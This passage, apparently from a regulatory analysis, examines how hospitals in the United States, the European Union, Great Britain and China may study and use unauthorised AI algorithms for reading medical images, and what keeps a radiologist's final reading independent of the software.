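The FDA rejected a similar argument in April 2026, when it denied the petition to exempt some radiology software from premarket review. The petition claimed that radiologists can readily detect changes that affect a tool's safety by looking at the images or through routine testing. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that the patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor cannot definitively tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

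The agency was discussing premarket review, so its answer does not settle what counts as confirmation in a study. Its reasoning still applies, because both arguments depend on a radiologist being able to catch the software's errors from the image. In Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, Lauren Nicola, who heads a radiology practice, similarly distinguishes tools whose answers doctors can double-check right away from tools whose answers they can't. Nicola is also chief medical officer of RevealDx, whose chief executive criticised the petition.

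Confirmation is harder still to establish when the algorithm flags nothing. If the radiologist then reports a normal scan, their agreement means little unless they searched as carefully as they would have alone. If they searched less carefully and missed a finding, the FDA's guidance on decision support counts the omission as automation bias. The FDA warns that this bias grows when people must act urgently, and for the same reason it does not accept that professionals can independently review a recommendation that supports an urgent decision.

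A radiologist's opinion recorded before the readout appears is much better evidence of independent confirmation than a reminder. It shows what the radiologist found alone, including in scans where the algorithm found nothing, and which readouts have no other support. It doesn't help with findings that the radiologist cannot see.

### One algorithm, three uses

Suppose a hospital has built an algorithm that scores screening mammograms from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of breast cancer. The FDA has not authorised it. Radiologists already read every mammogram and call some women back for more imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy.

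The hospital first runs the algorithm in shadow mode, storing its scores and later comparing them with diagnosed cancers. No score influences a woman's care, so the algorithm produces no diagnosis that needs confirming. This study probably qualifies for the exemption, although an IRB that followed Kentucky's suggestions might restrict it to archived mammograms.

Next, the hospital shows the score after the radiologist has recorded a decision, which the radiologist may then change. If a second look reveals a small mass, it confirms the score. But if the score is 9 and the breast looks normal, the radiologist has to ignore the score or call the woman back because of it. Mass General Brigham's text might allow the exemption here. A finding of non-significant risk is easier to defend, especially if the study plan lets a high score add a call-back but never lets a low score cancel one. The main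 harm would then be unnecessary tests, including some biopsies.

Finally, the hospital lets the algorithm decide who is called back. Women with high scores have further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, both established procedures separate from the algorithm. Women with low scores go home without anything to confirm that they are well, even though an overlooked cancer is the most serious possible error. The exemption would therefore probably not apply, and the study would probably need FDA approval as a significant-risk study.

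| Use of the score | What confirms it | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from everyone who provides care | Nothing needs confirmation, because no one acts on the score | Exempt, with IRB review |
| Shown after the radiologist's decision, and able only to add call-backs | A second look if the finding is visible, otherwise further tests | Non-significant risk, with IRB approval |
| Decides who is called back | Further tests after a high score, nothing after a low one | Significant risk, with FDA and IRB approval |

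An IRB could place the second study in a different category, and the FDA could overrule the IRB. Although all three studies use the same software, a hospital's approval for the first does not automatically cover the others.

### Can a hospital use its own tool without authorisation after the study?

The three routes cover investigations and do not permit a hospital that has answered its research questions to keep using an unauthorised tool. Part 812 also forbids sponsors to prolong an investigation unduly, so a hospital cannot leave the study open to keep using the tool.

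Mass General Brigham's guidance describes the next step as an internal decision. Once researchers have trained, tested and validated the software and completed all research on its safety or efficacy, "the appropriate clinical leadership and governing body" may approve it for operational use. Monitoring and related improvements can then continue without an IRB. The passage does not mention FDA authorisation, perhaps because the document is about research, but a reader could easily conclude that internal approval is enough.

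A hospital could defend this approach as part of medical practice. The radiologist is a licensed doctor, and the algorithm is one of the methods the radiologist uses to interpret a patient's images. The hospital doesn't sell the software or send it to anyone else. On this view, the hospital is providing a service, which is for state medical boards and the profession to oversee.

The federal device statute prevents the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a "legally marketed device" for any condition. This protection is the basis for off-label use, but it does not obviously extend to software that nobody has authorised for any use.

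The FDA also has a narrower policy on software that practitioners write themselves. According to Smith, licensed practitioners who develop software solely for their own practice or group practice do not, under certain circumstances, count as device manufacturers, but they do if they intend it for general use by other physicians. This may help a small group of radiologists who write a measurement tool for themselves. It is a weaker defence for a system of a dozen hospitals, or for a team that has applied for patents and plans to sell its software. The policy, as Smith describes it, also does not stop the software from being a device.

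Korfiatis and colleagues hold that the FDA's quality-system rules apply to in-house tools. They add that a hospital must have a formal process for managing changes to any algorithm that meets the definition of a device, with more oversight for riskier ones. Hospitals have to build these processes, which device companies already have.

A court ruling on laboratory-developed tests, a different kind of in-house product, has given hospitals a new argument. A laboratory designs and runs these tests itself, often without selling them to anyone else. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have gradually brought them under its device requirements. A federal district court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The court reasoned that such a test is a professional service rather than a physical product, and that Congress had already regulated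 laboratories under a separate law. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

A hospital's imaging algorithm may also run only on the hospital's own equipment, as part of a service that its professionals provide. Software is not a physical product in the ordinary sense either.

But the parallel has two serious weaknesses. First, Congress dealt with software directly in the Cures Act and declined to exclude software that analyses medical images, which implies that such software can be a device, whoever wrote it. Second, laboratories operate under a federal certification system that covers the quality of their testing, and Congress has created no equivalent for hospitals' image-analysis software. A court that accepted the hospitals' argument would therefore leave much less federal oversight in place than the Texas court did.

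The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and it did not concern imaging. The FDA has the better argument on the text of the statute, but the law on routine in-house use remains unsettled. A hospital that relies on the medical-practice argument accepts a legal risk, and its patients receive readouts that no outside body has reviewed.

### The petition to relax premarket review

The petition that the FDA denied in April 2026 came from Harrison.ai and would have changed the rules for companies rather than hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agency opened it for comment on 29 December 2025 and received more than 45 responses by the February deadline. The petition covered software that detects suspected abnormalities, helps diagnose them or moves urgent scans up the worklist. A manufacturer that already had clearance for one such product could have released others without a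 new 510(k) submission if it met conditions on training, transparency and monitoring after release.

Under the petition, each manufacturer would have assessed the risk of its own device and decided whether its monitoring plan was adequate. The FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate these plans, Carey reports. The agency also argued that success with one device does not prove that a company can develop the next one safely, since a detection task and a diagnostic score require different evidence.

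To support this, the agency cited several years of experience with one category of radiology software. Each submission it cleared had first gone on hold because of problems that included the performance testing or its results. In many cases, the company already had clearance for similar software.

Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every submission runs into trouble, the FDA's evidence requirements may be the problem. Both explanations are possible because the figure does not show how serious the faults were. But the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, so the process does not stop companies from reaching the market. The complaint is stronger for software that covers many findings at once, which Harrison.ai argues the current rules do not suit.

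The company now supports a proposal to accept tests of the software alone instead of studies that compare how radiologists perform with and without it. It argues that such tests can be enough because clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". The confirmation argument rests on the same assumption. Studies with radiologists are one of the main ways to test whether that verification works, so the assumption is a poor reason to drop them.

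Not all radiologists' organisations saw the petition as a way to reduce their workload. The Radiological Society of North America acknowledged that the petition had identified legitimate problems but opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. Andrew Menard, who directs radiology strategy at Johns Hopkins, told Rad AI that academic centres generally have the staff to monitor AI safety, and that the danger is greater at smaller places that lack those resources.

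The denial of the petition leaves the 510(k) requirement in place. The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, in which the agency reviews planned updates in advance. Even if the petition had succeeded, it would have done little for most in-house tools, because only manufacturers with an existing clearance could have used the exemption.

### Where report-drafting tools stand

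The FDA's position on software that drafts reports depends on where the findings come from. Under its decision-support guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that uses the radiologist's own findings to propose a summary, including a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. This applies only if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings or make measurements, it remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

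The two programs could produce identical paragraphs, but with one, a radiologist has already examined the scan and decided what it shows, while with the other, the software proposes the findings. Northwestern's model wrote its drafts from the X-ray itself, so it is clearly a device under this interpretation.

Mesko's September 2026 count found no device using generative AI on the FDA's list of authorised products. Aidoc, like Harrison.ai, has announced a breakthrough designation for a report-drafting tool, but neither designation is an authorisation. Aidoc's tool, First Read, analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

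A clearance for related software does not cover drafting either. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* reports that RadLogics had clearance for software that helps professionals review and analyse chest CT scans. The company promoted it as a "virtual resident" that made an initial review of the images and generated a report of any abnormalities. The FDA warned RadLogics that this went well beyond the clearance. Hospitals should therefore check the authorised use of a drafting feature even when it is part of a product they already own.

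The rules for these tools may change. The FDA (2026) describes a possible "competency assessment", modelled loosely on the training of doctors, in its announcement of an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Developers would first test the software on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering a risk scale based on the clinical significance of the software's task and how autonomously the software operates.

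On such a scale, a draft that a radiologist must edit and sign would presumably rank below a report that goes straight to the patient's doctor. The gap would depend on how much protection the FDA believes the radiologist provides. The paper is not policy or draft guidance, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

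## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China govern the same use?

Researchers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China can all study an unauthorised algorithm on patients' scans. The three systems differ mainly over routine use. An EU hospital may use software it built itself if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. In Great Britain, the regulator accepts in-house software without listing that condition, while China has no comparable exemption for imaging software. All three expect a clinician to evaluate the scan, but that duty comes mostly from radiation law and rules on medical practice rather than from device law.

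### Studies on patients in the European Union

The main EU law on devices, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, covers software intended for diagnosis. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) lists the lawful options for any product that counts as a device: a CE mark, in-house status, investigational status, custom manufacture for a patient, or an exceptional exemption from a national regulator. The group represents the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. A hospital with an unauthorised image-reading algorithm will usually have to choose between a study and the in-house option.

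A clinical investigation is a systematic study involving people that assesses a device's safety or performance. If the sponsor wants to use the results to obtain a CE mark, it applies to the national regulator, and an ethics committee reviews the plan.

The wait before a study can start depends on the software's risk class. Diagnostic software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if decisions based on it could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A study of class IIa or IIb software can generally start once the regulator has validated the application, unless the ethics committee objects or national law requires more. A study of class III software can start only after the regulator authorises it, normally within 45 days of validation.

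Many hospital studies have no commercial aim. Article 82 of the regulation applies a shorter list of conditions to them, including ethics review and informed consent, and leaves the rest to national law. The same study can therefore need different approvals in different member states.

Northwestern's study went ahead under a waiver of consent. The consent rule would make a similar study hard to do in Europe, because the Medical Device Regulation has an exception for emergencies but no general waiver for low-risk studies.

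Shadow mode is harder to classify because the study measures a device's performance, but the patients receive their usual care and contribute only their images. One ethics committee could treat these patients as participants in a clinical investigation, while another could treat the project as research on medical data, which comes under data protection law. A hospital should settle this with its ethics committee before it connects the algorithm to live scans.

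### What a hospital must do to use its own algorithm

Article 5(5) of the regulation allows a hospital to make a device and use it on its own patients without a CE mark. The article has applied since 26 May 2021. Software qualifies, and the Medical Device Coordination Group gives an in-house program used on site by health professionals as an example. The hospital still has to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, which include managing the risk of errors by users. It must also meet the following conditions:

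- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets the patient group's specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It gives the national regulator information about the device on request.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement the device does not fully meet.
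- It documents the device's design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose, and makes the device accordingly.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The exemption does not cover devices made on an industrial scale. Member states can also restrict particular types of in-house device and inspect the hospitals that make them. Some have their own notification arrangements, such as Ireland, where hospitals can notify the national regulator of their in-house activities, according to HPRA's *Health institutions*.

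These conditions are more demanding than internal approval by a hospital committee. The public declaration, which has no equivalent in the published American deployments, lets patients and outside researchers find out which algorithms a hospital has built. But nobody outside the hospital has to assess an algorithm before the hospital uses it on patients, so outside scrutiny depends largely on whether the national regulator asks for the documents.

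### The test for an equivalent product

The condition on equivalent products is the hardest for imaging software to meet, because companies already sell CE-marked tools for many common findings. A hospital has to search its own member state's market before it first makes the device and repeat the search regularly.

To judge equivalence, the hospital compares the technical, biological and clinical characteristics of the two devices. For software, the technical and clinical characteristics matter most, including how the algorithm works, its critical performance, the disease, the patients and the intended users. The coordination group accepts a difference in patient population as a reason, for example when a children's hospital finds that the marketed devices are intended only for adults and the relevant values differ significantly between children and adults. A device that a hospital makes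 purely for financial reasons, with no clinical need, falls outside the exemption.

If a company later markets an equivalent CE-marked product that meets the patients' needs, the hospital should begin moving to that product, although the hospital's original justification remains valid for the period when it started. The guidance sets no deadline for the move.

This policy gives patients access to tools that no company sells while favouring products that an outside body has assessed. Its weakness is that a CE-marked algorithm may perform no better on a hospital's patients than one the hospital trained on its own scans. The exemption allows for this through the words "appropriate level of performance", but to rely on that wording the hospital would need to compare the two algorithms fairly on its own scans, which is another good use for shadow mode.

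### Where an in-house tool stops being in-house

A hospital group can share an algorithm among its sites if they all belong to one legal entity. The exemption does not cover sharing between separate entities, even if the hospitals work closely together and share the algorithm for free. Radiologists may use the software remotely as long as the hospital does not make it available to another entity. The hospital may send the results to the patient or to another institution.

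Under Article 6(2), a device used commercially to provide a diagnostic service at a distance must comply with the whole regulation, even if the service is free. A hospital that reads scans for outside clinics as a business therefore can't rely on its in-house status for those scans.

The regulation sets a limit on industrial scale but does not define the term. The coordination group suggests considering production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process together. It adds that a laboratory test does not become industrial just because the laboratory analyses many specimens. By analogy, an algorithm like Mayo's body-composition tool, which runs thousands of times a week, would not exceed the limit on volume alone.

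A hospital can also become a device maker without writing any code. If it decides as an institution to use a CE-marked product for a different purpose, the in-house conditions in Article 5(5) apply to that use. National rules govern an individual radiologist's off-label use. The device rules do not cover software that companies label "for research use only" while researchers use it purely for research, but a hospital that gives it a diagnostic purpose has to meet the in-house conditions itself, despite the label.

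Hospitals should also evaluate and document critical changes when an algorithm is updated. In the Utrecht platform, Leiner and colleagues keep old versions of an algorithm available alongside new ones and suggest a change log. A radiologist tracking a patient's brain disease can then analyse scans from different years with the same version and avoid mistaking a software change for a change in the disease.

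### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, applies in addition to the device rules. It exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system enters use, except tests in real-world conditions. As first adopted, the Act created a procedure for real-world tests in listed fields such as recruitment, but left tests of medical devices to the laws on those products. A study that tests an unauthorised imaging algorithm on patients therefore still has to follow the clinical investigation rules.

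The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A medical device that is an AI system, or that uses one as a safety component, is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Commercial image-reading software usually meets this test because it is in class IIa or higher. A tool that meets Article 5(5) needs no outside assessment, so it is probably not high-risk under this test. This is odd, because a tool that gets less outside scrutiny under device law would also have fewer duties under the AI Act.

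Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could meet these requirements without having a radiologist read every scan, because the Act does not specify how often a person must check the system's results.

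These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety legislation, which include medical devices.

The more direct European requirement for a human reader comes from the Euratom basic safety standards, a 2013 directive on radiation protection. It makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure to radiation, including evaluating the outcome. National law determines which health professionals can be practitioners. The directive covers X-rays and CT but not MRI or ultrasound, which do not use ionising radiation.

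The directive also leaves room for disagreement about how a practitioner may carry out the evaluation. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal. A CE mark does not override national radiation law, but this one shows that a device can be authorised to report some scans without a human reader.

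### How the European rules may change

In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) began a revision of the device regulation and its counterpart for laboratory diagnostics. The proposal would let hospitals transfer in-house devices to other institutions in some circumstances. According to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, transfers would have to be in the interest of public health, and hospitals would have to give regulators less information than they do now.

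Lawyers' accounts conflict over whether hospitals would still have to show that no equivalent product exists. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that this condition would disappear, without distinguishing between types of device. But A&O Shearman's *EU Commission proposes much anticipated MDR and IVDR revision* and Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* both say it would disappear only for laboratory diagnostics. The more specific accounts are probably right, in which case hospitals would still have to meet the condition for imaging algorithms.

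The European Parliament is still working on its version. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* describes a draft report of 1 July 2026 with more than 130 amendments. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, reports that the public health committee then adopted a position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, and that the full Parliament is expected to vote on it during the 14–17 December plenary session. Parliament would then have to negotiate the final text with the member states' governments.

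The committee proposes to give in-house devices some flexibility, remove AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules, and ask the Commission to write rules tailored to medical AI. But it also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The duties due in August 2028 could therefore change considerably before they apply to radiology.

### The United Kingdom: studies and the AI Airlock

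In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A manufacturer that wants to test an unauthorised device on patients to support its marketing must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before the study starts. The study can go ahead if the agency does not object and a research ethics committee approves it.

The MHRA has generally not required notification when a hospital tests its own device on its own patients and has no plan to market it. A team that plans to start a company around its algorithm should therefore expect to notify the agency, even if the software and patients are the same as in a purely academic study.

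The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, launched in 2024, in which it works with developers and the health service to test how the rules apply to AI devices. The first group of products included a Philips tool that uses generative AI to write the concluding "impression" of a radiology report. The scheme lets the regulator examine problems such as invented findings before it decides what evidence to require. Taking part does not authorise a product for the market, so a hospital still needs a lawful route to use it on patients.

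### The British exemption for in-house software

Britain's exemption for hospitals has a weaker legal basis than the European one. According to MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, the 2002 regulations contain a written exemption for laboratory diagnostic devices but not for other devices, including software. However, earlier guidance allowed hospitals to apply the exemption more widely, and the agency recognises this as a long-standing practice. In guidance updated in January 2026, it tells hospitals to treat the exemption as covering all devices while it prepares formal rules.

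The hospital must use the device on its own premises or in the immediate vicinity, and must not transfer it to another legal entity. It must also follow leading practice guidelines. The MHRA's listed conditions do not require that equivalent products be unavailable, so a hospital can build an alternative to a product already on sale, which would be difficult to justify in the EU.

This gives hospitals more freedom to choose the algorithm that works best on their own scans, but they rely on the regulator's tolerance rather than on legislation. The MHRA can change its guidance more easily than Parliament can change a statute. If a patient sued over an error, the hospital could cite the guidance as evidence that it had followed official advice, but the guidance could not create an exemption that the regulations lack.

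A National Health Service (NHS) trust, the body that runs one or more public hospitals, is a single legal entity, so it can share an algorithm among its own sites if a designated officer oversees the devices and each use meets the premises condition. It cannot lend or give the algorithm to another trust under the exemption, though the MHRA is considering whether to allow such transfers. A hospital can hire a company to help build the software if the hospital keeps enough control over the work and remains responsible for the result.

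The premises condition suits physical equipment better than software, because an algorithm may run on a distant server while a radiologist reads the scan at home. The MHRA's main example of use outside the premises is a device that a patient takes home, so it is unclear how the condition applies to remote reading. A hospital with radiologists who work from home would be wise to ask the agency.

Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulation under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trading arrangement. A hospital in Belfast must therefore justify the lack of an equivalent product, while one in Glasgow does not have to. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* confirms that the proposed EU amendments would also apply in Northern Ireland.

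British radiation law requires a person to evaluate X-rays and CT scans, so software cannot take on this role. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer, such as an NHS trust, to ensure that staff record a clinical evaluation of each patient exposure. The evaluator, who is often a radiologist but can be a radiographer or another doctor, must have adequate training and the employer's authority to evaluate images. Like the EU's rules, these regulations do not cover MRI or ultrasound.

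### China: trials first, with no exemption for in-house imaging

China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, generally puts AI software in class III, the highest-risk class, if it assists diagnostic decisions and its algorithm has no established record in medicine. To register such software, a developer can run a clinical trial under good clinical practice rules that took effect in 2022. A hospital ethics committee must approve the trial, and the sponsor must file it with the provincial regulator. The national regulator must also approve a trial in advance only if the device is in a short catalogue of high-risk devices, mostly implants.

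Doctors can also run investigator-initiated studies, which are not meant to support a product's registration. National measures in force since October 2024 require the hospital to review the study's scientific value and ethics and to register the study on a national system. Shadow mode fits well within the category of observational studies, which may not add an experimental intervention or expose participants to risks beyond those of ordinary care.

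Showing the readouts to radiologists looks more like an intervention. Under the measures, interventional studies should generally use marketed products within their approved purposes or under clinical guidelines. A hospital that wants radiologists to see an unregistered algorithm's readouts would therefore have a stronger legal basis if it ran a device trial.

Once the study ends, the hospital has few legal ways to keep using the algorithm. The State Council's main device regulation, revised in 2021, forbids hospitals to use devices that lack the required registration. It lets qualified hospitals develop their own laboratory test reagents when no product of the same type is on the Chinese market, and use them internally under a doctor's guidance. That exception resembles Article 5(5) but does not cover imaging software.

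Chinese authorities have said explicitly that AI should not replace the doctor. The health ministry's 2017 standard for AI-assisted diagnosis treated the software's result as a reference and reserved the final diagnosis for a qualified clinician. The ministry has since revised the list of restricted technologies for which it wrote the standard, so it is less certain that the standard still applies. Rules from 2022 forbid AI software from standing in for a doctor in online consultations. The 2021 law on physicians is broader and requires doctors to examine a case personally before they sign medical certificates.

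The Chinese government strictly limits unregistered AI tools but strongly supports the rapid adoption of registered ones. In November 2025, the National Health Commission and other agencies set a goal for most larger hospitals to use AI assistance in image diagnosis by 2030.

### One CT algorithm under three systems

Suppose a public hospital builds an algorithm that flags suspected bleeding on adults' head CT scans. The hospital does not plan to sell the software. Companies already offer CE-marked products for the same task, and a missed haemorrhage could kill a patient.

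| Stage | European Union | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-mode study | Ethics review, with possible investigation rules under national law | Ethics review, generally without notifying the MHRA | Investigator-initiated study, with ethics review and registration |
| Study with visible flags | Clinical investigation under Article 82 and national law, with consent | Ethics review, generally without notifying the MHRA | Device trial is the safer route |
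| Routine use without authorisation | Only if the marketed products do not meet the patients' needs | Allowed under MHRA guidance, on the hospital's own premises | Prohibited |
| Human evaluation of the scan | A practitioner, under national radiation law | A trained person whom the employer has authorised | A qualified doctor |

The rules differ most once the studies end. The British hospital can put the algorithm into routine use if it follows the practice guidelines. The EU hospital would first have to show that the marketed products perform inadequately on its patients, for example by missing a type of bleed that its own algorithm detects. The Chinese hospital would have to register the software or stop using it. In the United States, the law on routine in-house use is unsettled, so the outcome would be harder to predict than in any of the three.

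If the hospital had built the algorithm for young children and the marketed products covered only adults, the European answer could change to yes, but the British and Chinese answers would stay the same. If the algorithm read MRI instead of CT, the British and European radiation rules would no longer guarantee a human evaluation, and the hospital would have to rely on professional standards and its own policies to keep one.

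## What makes the final reading the radiologist's own, and who answers for it?

A signature on a radiology report identifies who is responsible for it but does not show how that person reached the conclusion, because a radiologist who searched the whole scan and one who skimmed an AI draft sign in the same way. US federal rules require a qualified person to interpret scans, whether or not the software is authorised, but they do not require a record of what that person thought before seeing the AI's output. That record can matter a great deal if a missed finding harms a patient, because experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag is harder to defend.

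### What an independent reading requires

A reading is independent if the radiologist could have disagreed with the algorithm and acted on that disagreement. For anyone else to be able to verify this, the hospital needs to provide five things:

- access to the original images, not only the slices or outlines that the algorithm picked out
- time to search them
- a reader who is competent to judge the finding
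- authority for that reader to overrule the readout
- a record of the reader's opinion from before they saw the readout.

Whether a radiologist can check an algorithm's output depends on the finding as well as the radiologist's expertise. A chest specialist can judge a flagged lung nodule, but even an expert cannot check a finding that is invisible on the images.

Time is probably the easiest of the five to lose. If a department lengthens its worklists to match the time that AI drafts are supposed to save, its radiologists lose the time they would have used to catch the drafts' errors. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias may be stronger when a radiologist is tired or a department lacks the staff to supervise AI output.

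### Federal rules that require a human reader

The most detailed US rules apply to mammograms. Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, a physician who interprets them must have a state medical licence, either specialist certification or at least three months' training in reading mammograms, and 60 hours of education in the subject. New readers must generally have interpreted 240 examinations under supervision within six months, and must then interpret at least 960 every two years. The report must name the interpreting physician, who must work from the original images, not digitised copies of film.

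An algorithm can't be the interpreting physician because it has no medical licence. The definitions in eCFR's *Mammography* also require a supervising physician who interprets a mammogram jointly with a less experienced one to review, discuss and confirm the diagnosis and sign the report. Those steps would be a reasonable minimum for AI drafts too, except for the discussion, because there is no other physician to discuss the draft with.

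The mammography standards also create a difficulty for investigational tools, because they require all devices used in mammography to have met the FDA's applicable premarket requirements. The definition of mammography excludes breast X-rays performed with "an investigational mammography device" in a study under part 812, but it doesn't specify whether an algorithm that analyses an ordinary mammogram is such a device. If it isn't, the hospital would have to argue that no premarket requirement applies to a tool in a lawful study. If it is, the examination may fall outside the standards, including the requirement for a qualified reader. A hospital that wants to show radiologists scores from an unauthorised algorithm should ask the FDA which interpretation applies, and keep the qualified reader in either case.

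At hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, the radiologist or other practitioner must sign reports of "his or her interpretations", according to FindLaw's *Condition of participation*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme, and its *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) tells inspectors to check that the person who signed also read and evaluated the findings. CMS counts MRI and ultrasound as radiologic services, so this rule covers scans that European radiation law leaves out.

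However, the CMS guidance predates AI-drafted reports. It clearly rules out signing a report without reading the scan, but a hospital might argue that a radiologist "evaluates the findings" by checking an algorithm's list. Inspectors who review signed reports would have trouble telling the difference. The rule doesn't always require a radiologist either, since the hospital's medical staff decide which tests need one.

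| Condition | US mammography standards | Medicare conditions for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | The physician must interpret them in their original form | The hospital must keep image records for at least five years |
| Time to read | No minimum | No minimum |
| Competence | Fixed training and reading volumes | Medical staff set the criteria |
| Authority to overrule | Implied, because a named physician interprets the scan | Implied, because the signer reports their own interpretation |
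| Opinion before the readout | No record required | No record required |

### State laws

States regulate medical practice, and some have begun to regulate doctors' use of AI. AuntMinnie's *3 predictions on how AI could affect radiology* identifies disclosure to patients as one focus of the laws states have passed.

Texas goes further in Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and follow the state medical board's standards when reviewing the records the AI creates. The use must also comply with other state and federal law, so a hospital that breaks the FDA's device rules could also break Texas law. Practitioners must tell patients that they use AI.

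Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on messages to patients about clinical information that are written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A radiologist's review can therefore remove the duty to disclose in California, but not in Texas.

### When to show the readout

Asking the radiologist to record an opinion before the readout appears protects independence more than any other design choice. Northwestern's study of AI drafts lacked such a record.

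The main objection is the extra time. A full second reading of every scan could cancel the savings that led the hospital to try the tool. An early opinion is also of little use if the radiologist glances at the scan and types "normal" just to reveal the readout. A hospital can save time by asking for a short structured opinion on the finding under study, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and requiring a second look only if the algorithm disagrees. However, this gives less protection against errors that the radiologist and the algorithm both make.

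### Labelling the readout as investigational

US rules require a label on investigational software in non-significant-risk studies, but they don't specify how prominently it must appear beside each readout. An on-screen label is easy to add and helps radiologists who use several tools and may not remember which are authorised. It also supports a decision to overrule the software.

An "investigational" label that appears on every scan soon becomes easy to ignore. A cautious radiologist may instead dismiss correct flags because of it. The label doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, so if the hospital has the tool's error rates on local patients from shadow mode, it should add them, along with the number of scans they are based on. Otherwise, it should state on the label that the error rates are unknown.

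### Whether to store the readout

The article *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on images in the PACS. These records let the hospital reconstruct what the radiologist saw if a patient later comes to harm. They also let the next doctor understand why a report mentions something hard to find on the images, such as a 6-millimetre nodule.

Storing an investigational tool's output permanently in the PACS can also spread an error. A radiologist who opens the scan for comparison two years later may see an old flag, perhaps without its investigational label. If the flag was wrong, it can mislead someone who never took part in the study, and their reading of the new scan is no longer fully independent.

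Keeping readouts out of the patient's record avoids this but makes it harder to investigate an error. It also may not protect the hospital in court, since a judge could order the hospital to hand over research files. Medicare requires hospitals to keep "reports and printouts" for five years but doesn't specify whether these include AI readouts.

Hospitals should probably keep a separate log that links each readout to its scan and records the software version and when the radiologist saw the readout. If a readout changed the diagnosis or led to another test, the report should also mention the readout, because the patient's other doctors need to know why that decision was made.

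### Naming the algorithm in the report

Measurements made by AI are easy to label as such, and Mayo's reports already do this. A doctor who sees an unexpected change between an older kidney volume and a new one can then consider whether the use of AI explains it.

Draft text is harder to label. Northwestern's radiologists often changed much of the wording, and a reader would gain little from knowing which words came from the model. Labels could also suggest that radiologists take less responsibility for the AI's sentences than for their own, which would defeat the purpose of the signature.

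A single statement at the end of the report avoids most of these problems. It could name the software and version, note that it is investigational, and confirm that the radiologist examined the images. Brady and colleagues support at least the disclosure, since they want hospitals to tell patients about AI use. Like Northwestern's attestation, the statement would not prove that the reading was independent.

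### When the radiologist and the algorithm disagree

The simplest rule is that the radiologist decides, which is quick and leaves no doubt about who is responsible. But the radiologist is then judging a challenge to their own reading, and someone who has just reported a scan as normal may be reluctant to see it differently.

Some hospitals may prefer to ask another radiologist, who should read the scan before learning what the first radiologist or the algorithm concluded. The extra work depends on how many false alarms the algorithm raises. At the rate of Northwestern's pneumothorax program, false alarms would require only about two extra readings a week across the health system. Hospitals would need far more staff if an algorithm wrongly flagged one scan in 20.

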